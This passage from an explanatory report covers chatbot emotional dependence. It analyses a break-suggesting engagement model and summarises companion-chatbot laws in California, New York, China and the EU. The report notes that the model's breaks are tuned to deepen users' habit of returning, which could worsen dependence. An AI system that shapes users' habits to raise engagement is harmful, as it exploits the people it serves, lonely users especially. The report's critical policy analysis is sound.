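In these equations, the rate of visits settles at a constant value. If γ = δ and β = 4α, that value is 0.75 with no breaks and 1 when the system suggests a break at half of all visits. With these breaks, the user sees less content (0.5 instead of 0.75) but visits a third more often, because they never get completely fed up. When β is less than 2α, breaks only reduce visits.

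The system suggests breaks to increase long-term engagement, which is the goal Saig and Rosenfeld set for it. This could reduce mindless scrolling at no cost to the company. It might not help with emotional dependence, and could even be harmful, since the person forms a stronger habit of returning. If a user's interest never ran down (δ = 0), as might happen with a lonely person using a companion chatbot, the system would have no reason to suggest breaks. The model doesn't include mood. To use it, a company needs good predictions of each user's engagement under different break schedules. In the published tests, which used simulated visits based on two real datasets, the method clearly beat short-sighted alternatives.

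### What the law requires on emotional dependence

Some companies, including OpenAI, test their models for emotional reliance, but the legal duties in the United States mostly concern children. California's 2025 law requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors that they are talking to an AI and should take breaks (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). These reminders come every three hours (Associated Press, 2025). In September 2026 California also began to require annual child-safety risk assessments and independent audits (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). New York regulates the chatbot's replies. From 1 January 2027, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits twelve chatbot features for users under 18, with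 penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The prohibited features include flattery, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and any use of personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. The last of these prohibitions would block much of the adaptation that relies on memory. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes a policy analyst who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, most of which take effect in 2027. These laws generally require reasonable measures to prevent emotional dependency in minors (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026).

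China's rules also cover adults, and apply to services that simulate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they took effect on 15 July 2026 and hold providers liable for violations. According to Ifländer and colleagues, Article 10 calls for emotional boundaries and for preventing users from becoming overdependent on chatbots or replacing social contact with them. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes this article as a design requirement, so it applies earlier in development than New York's list of prohibited outputs. The European Union's AI Act has no comparable rule. According to Ifländer and colleagues, it mentions emotion only in connection with systems that infer it from biometric data such as faces, and it bans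 those systems in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes. The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but Ifländer and colleagues doubt that this prevents attachment. They cite evidence that some users still perceive a chatbot as human after a company has told them otherwise.
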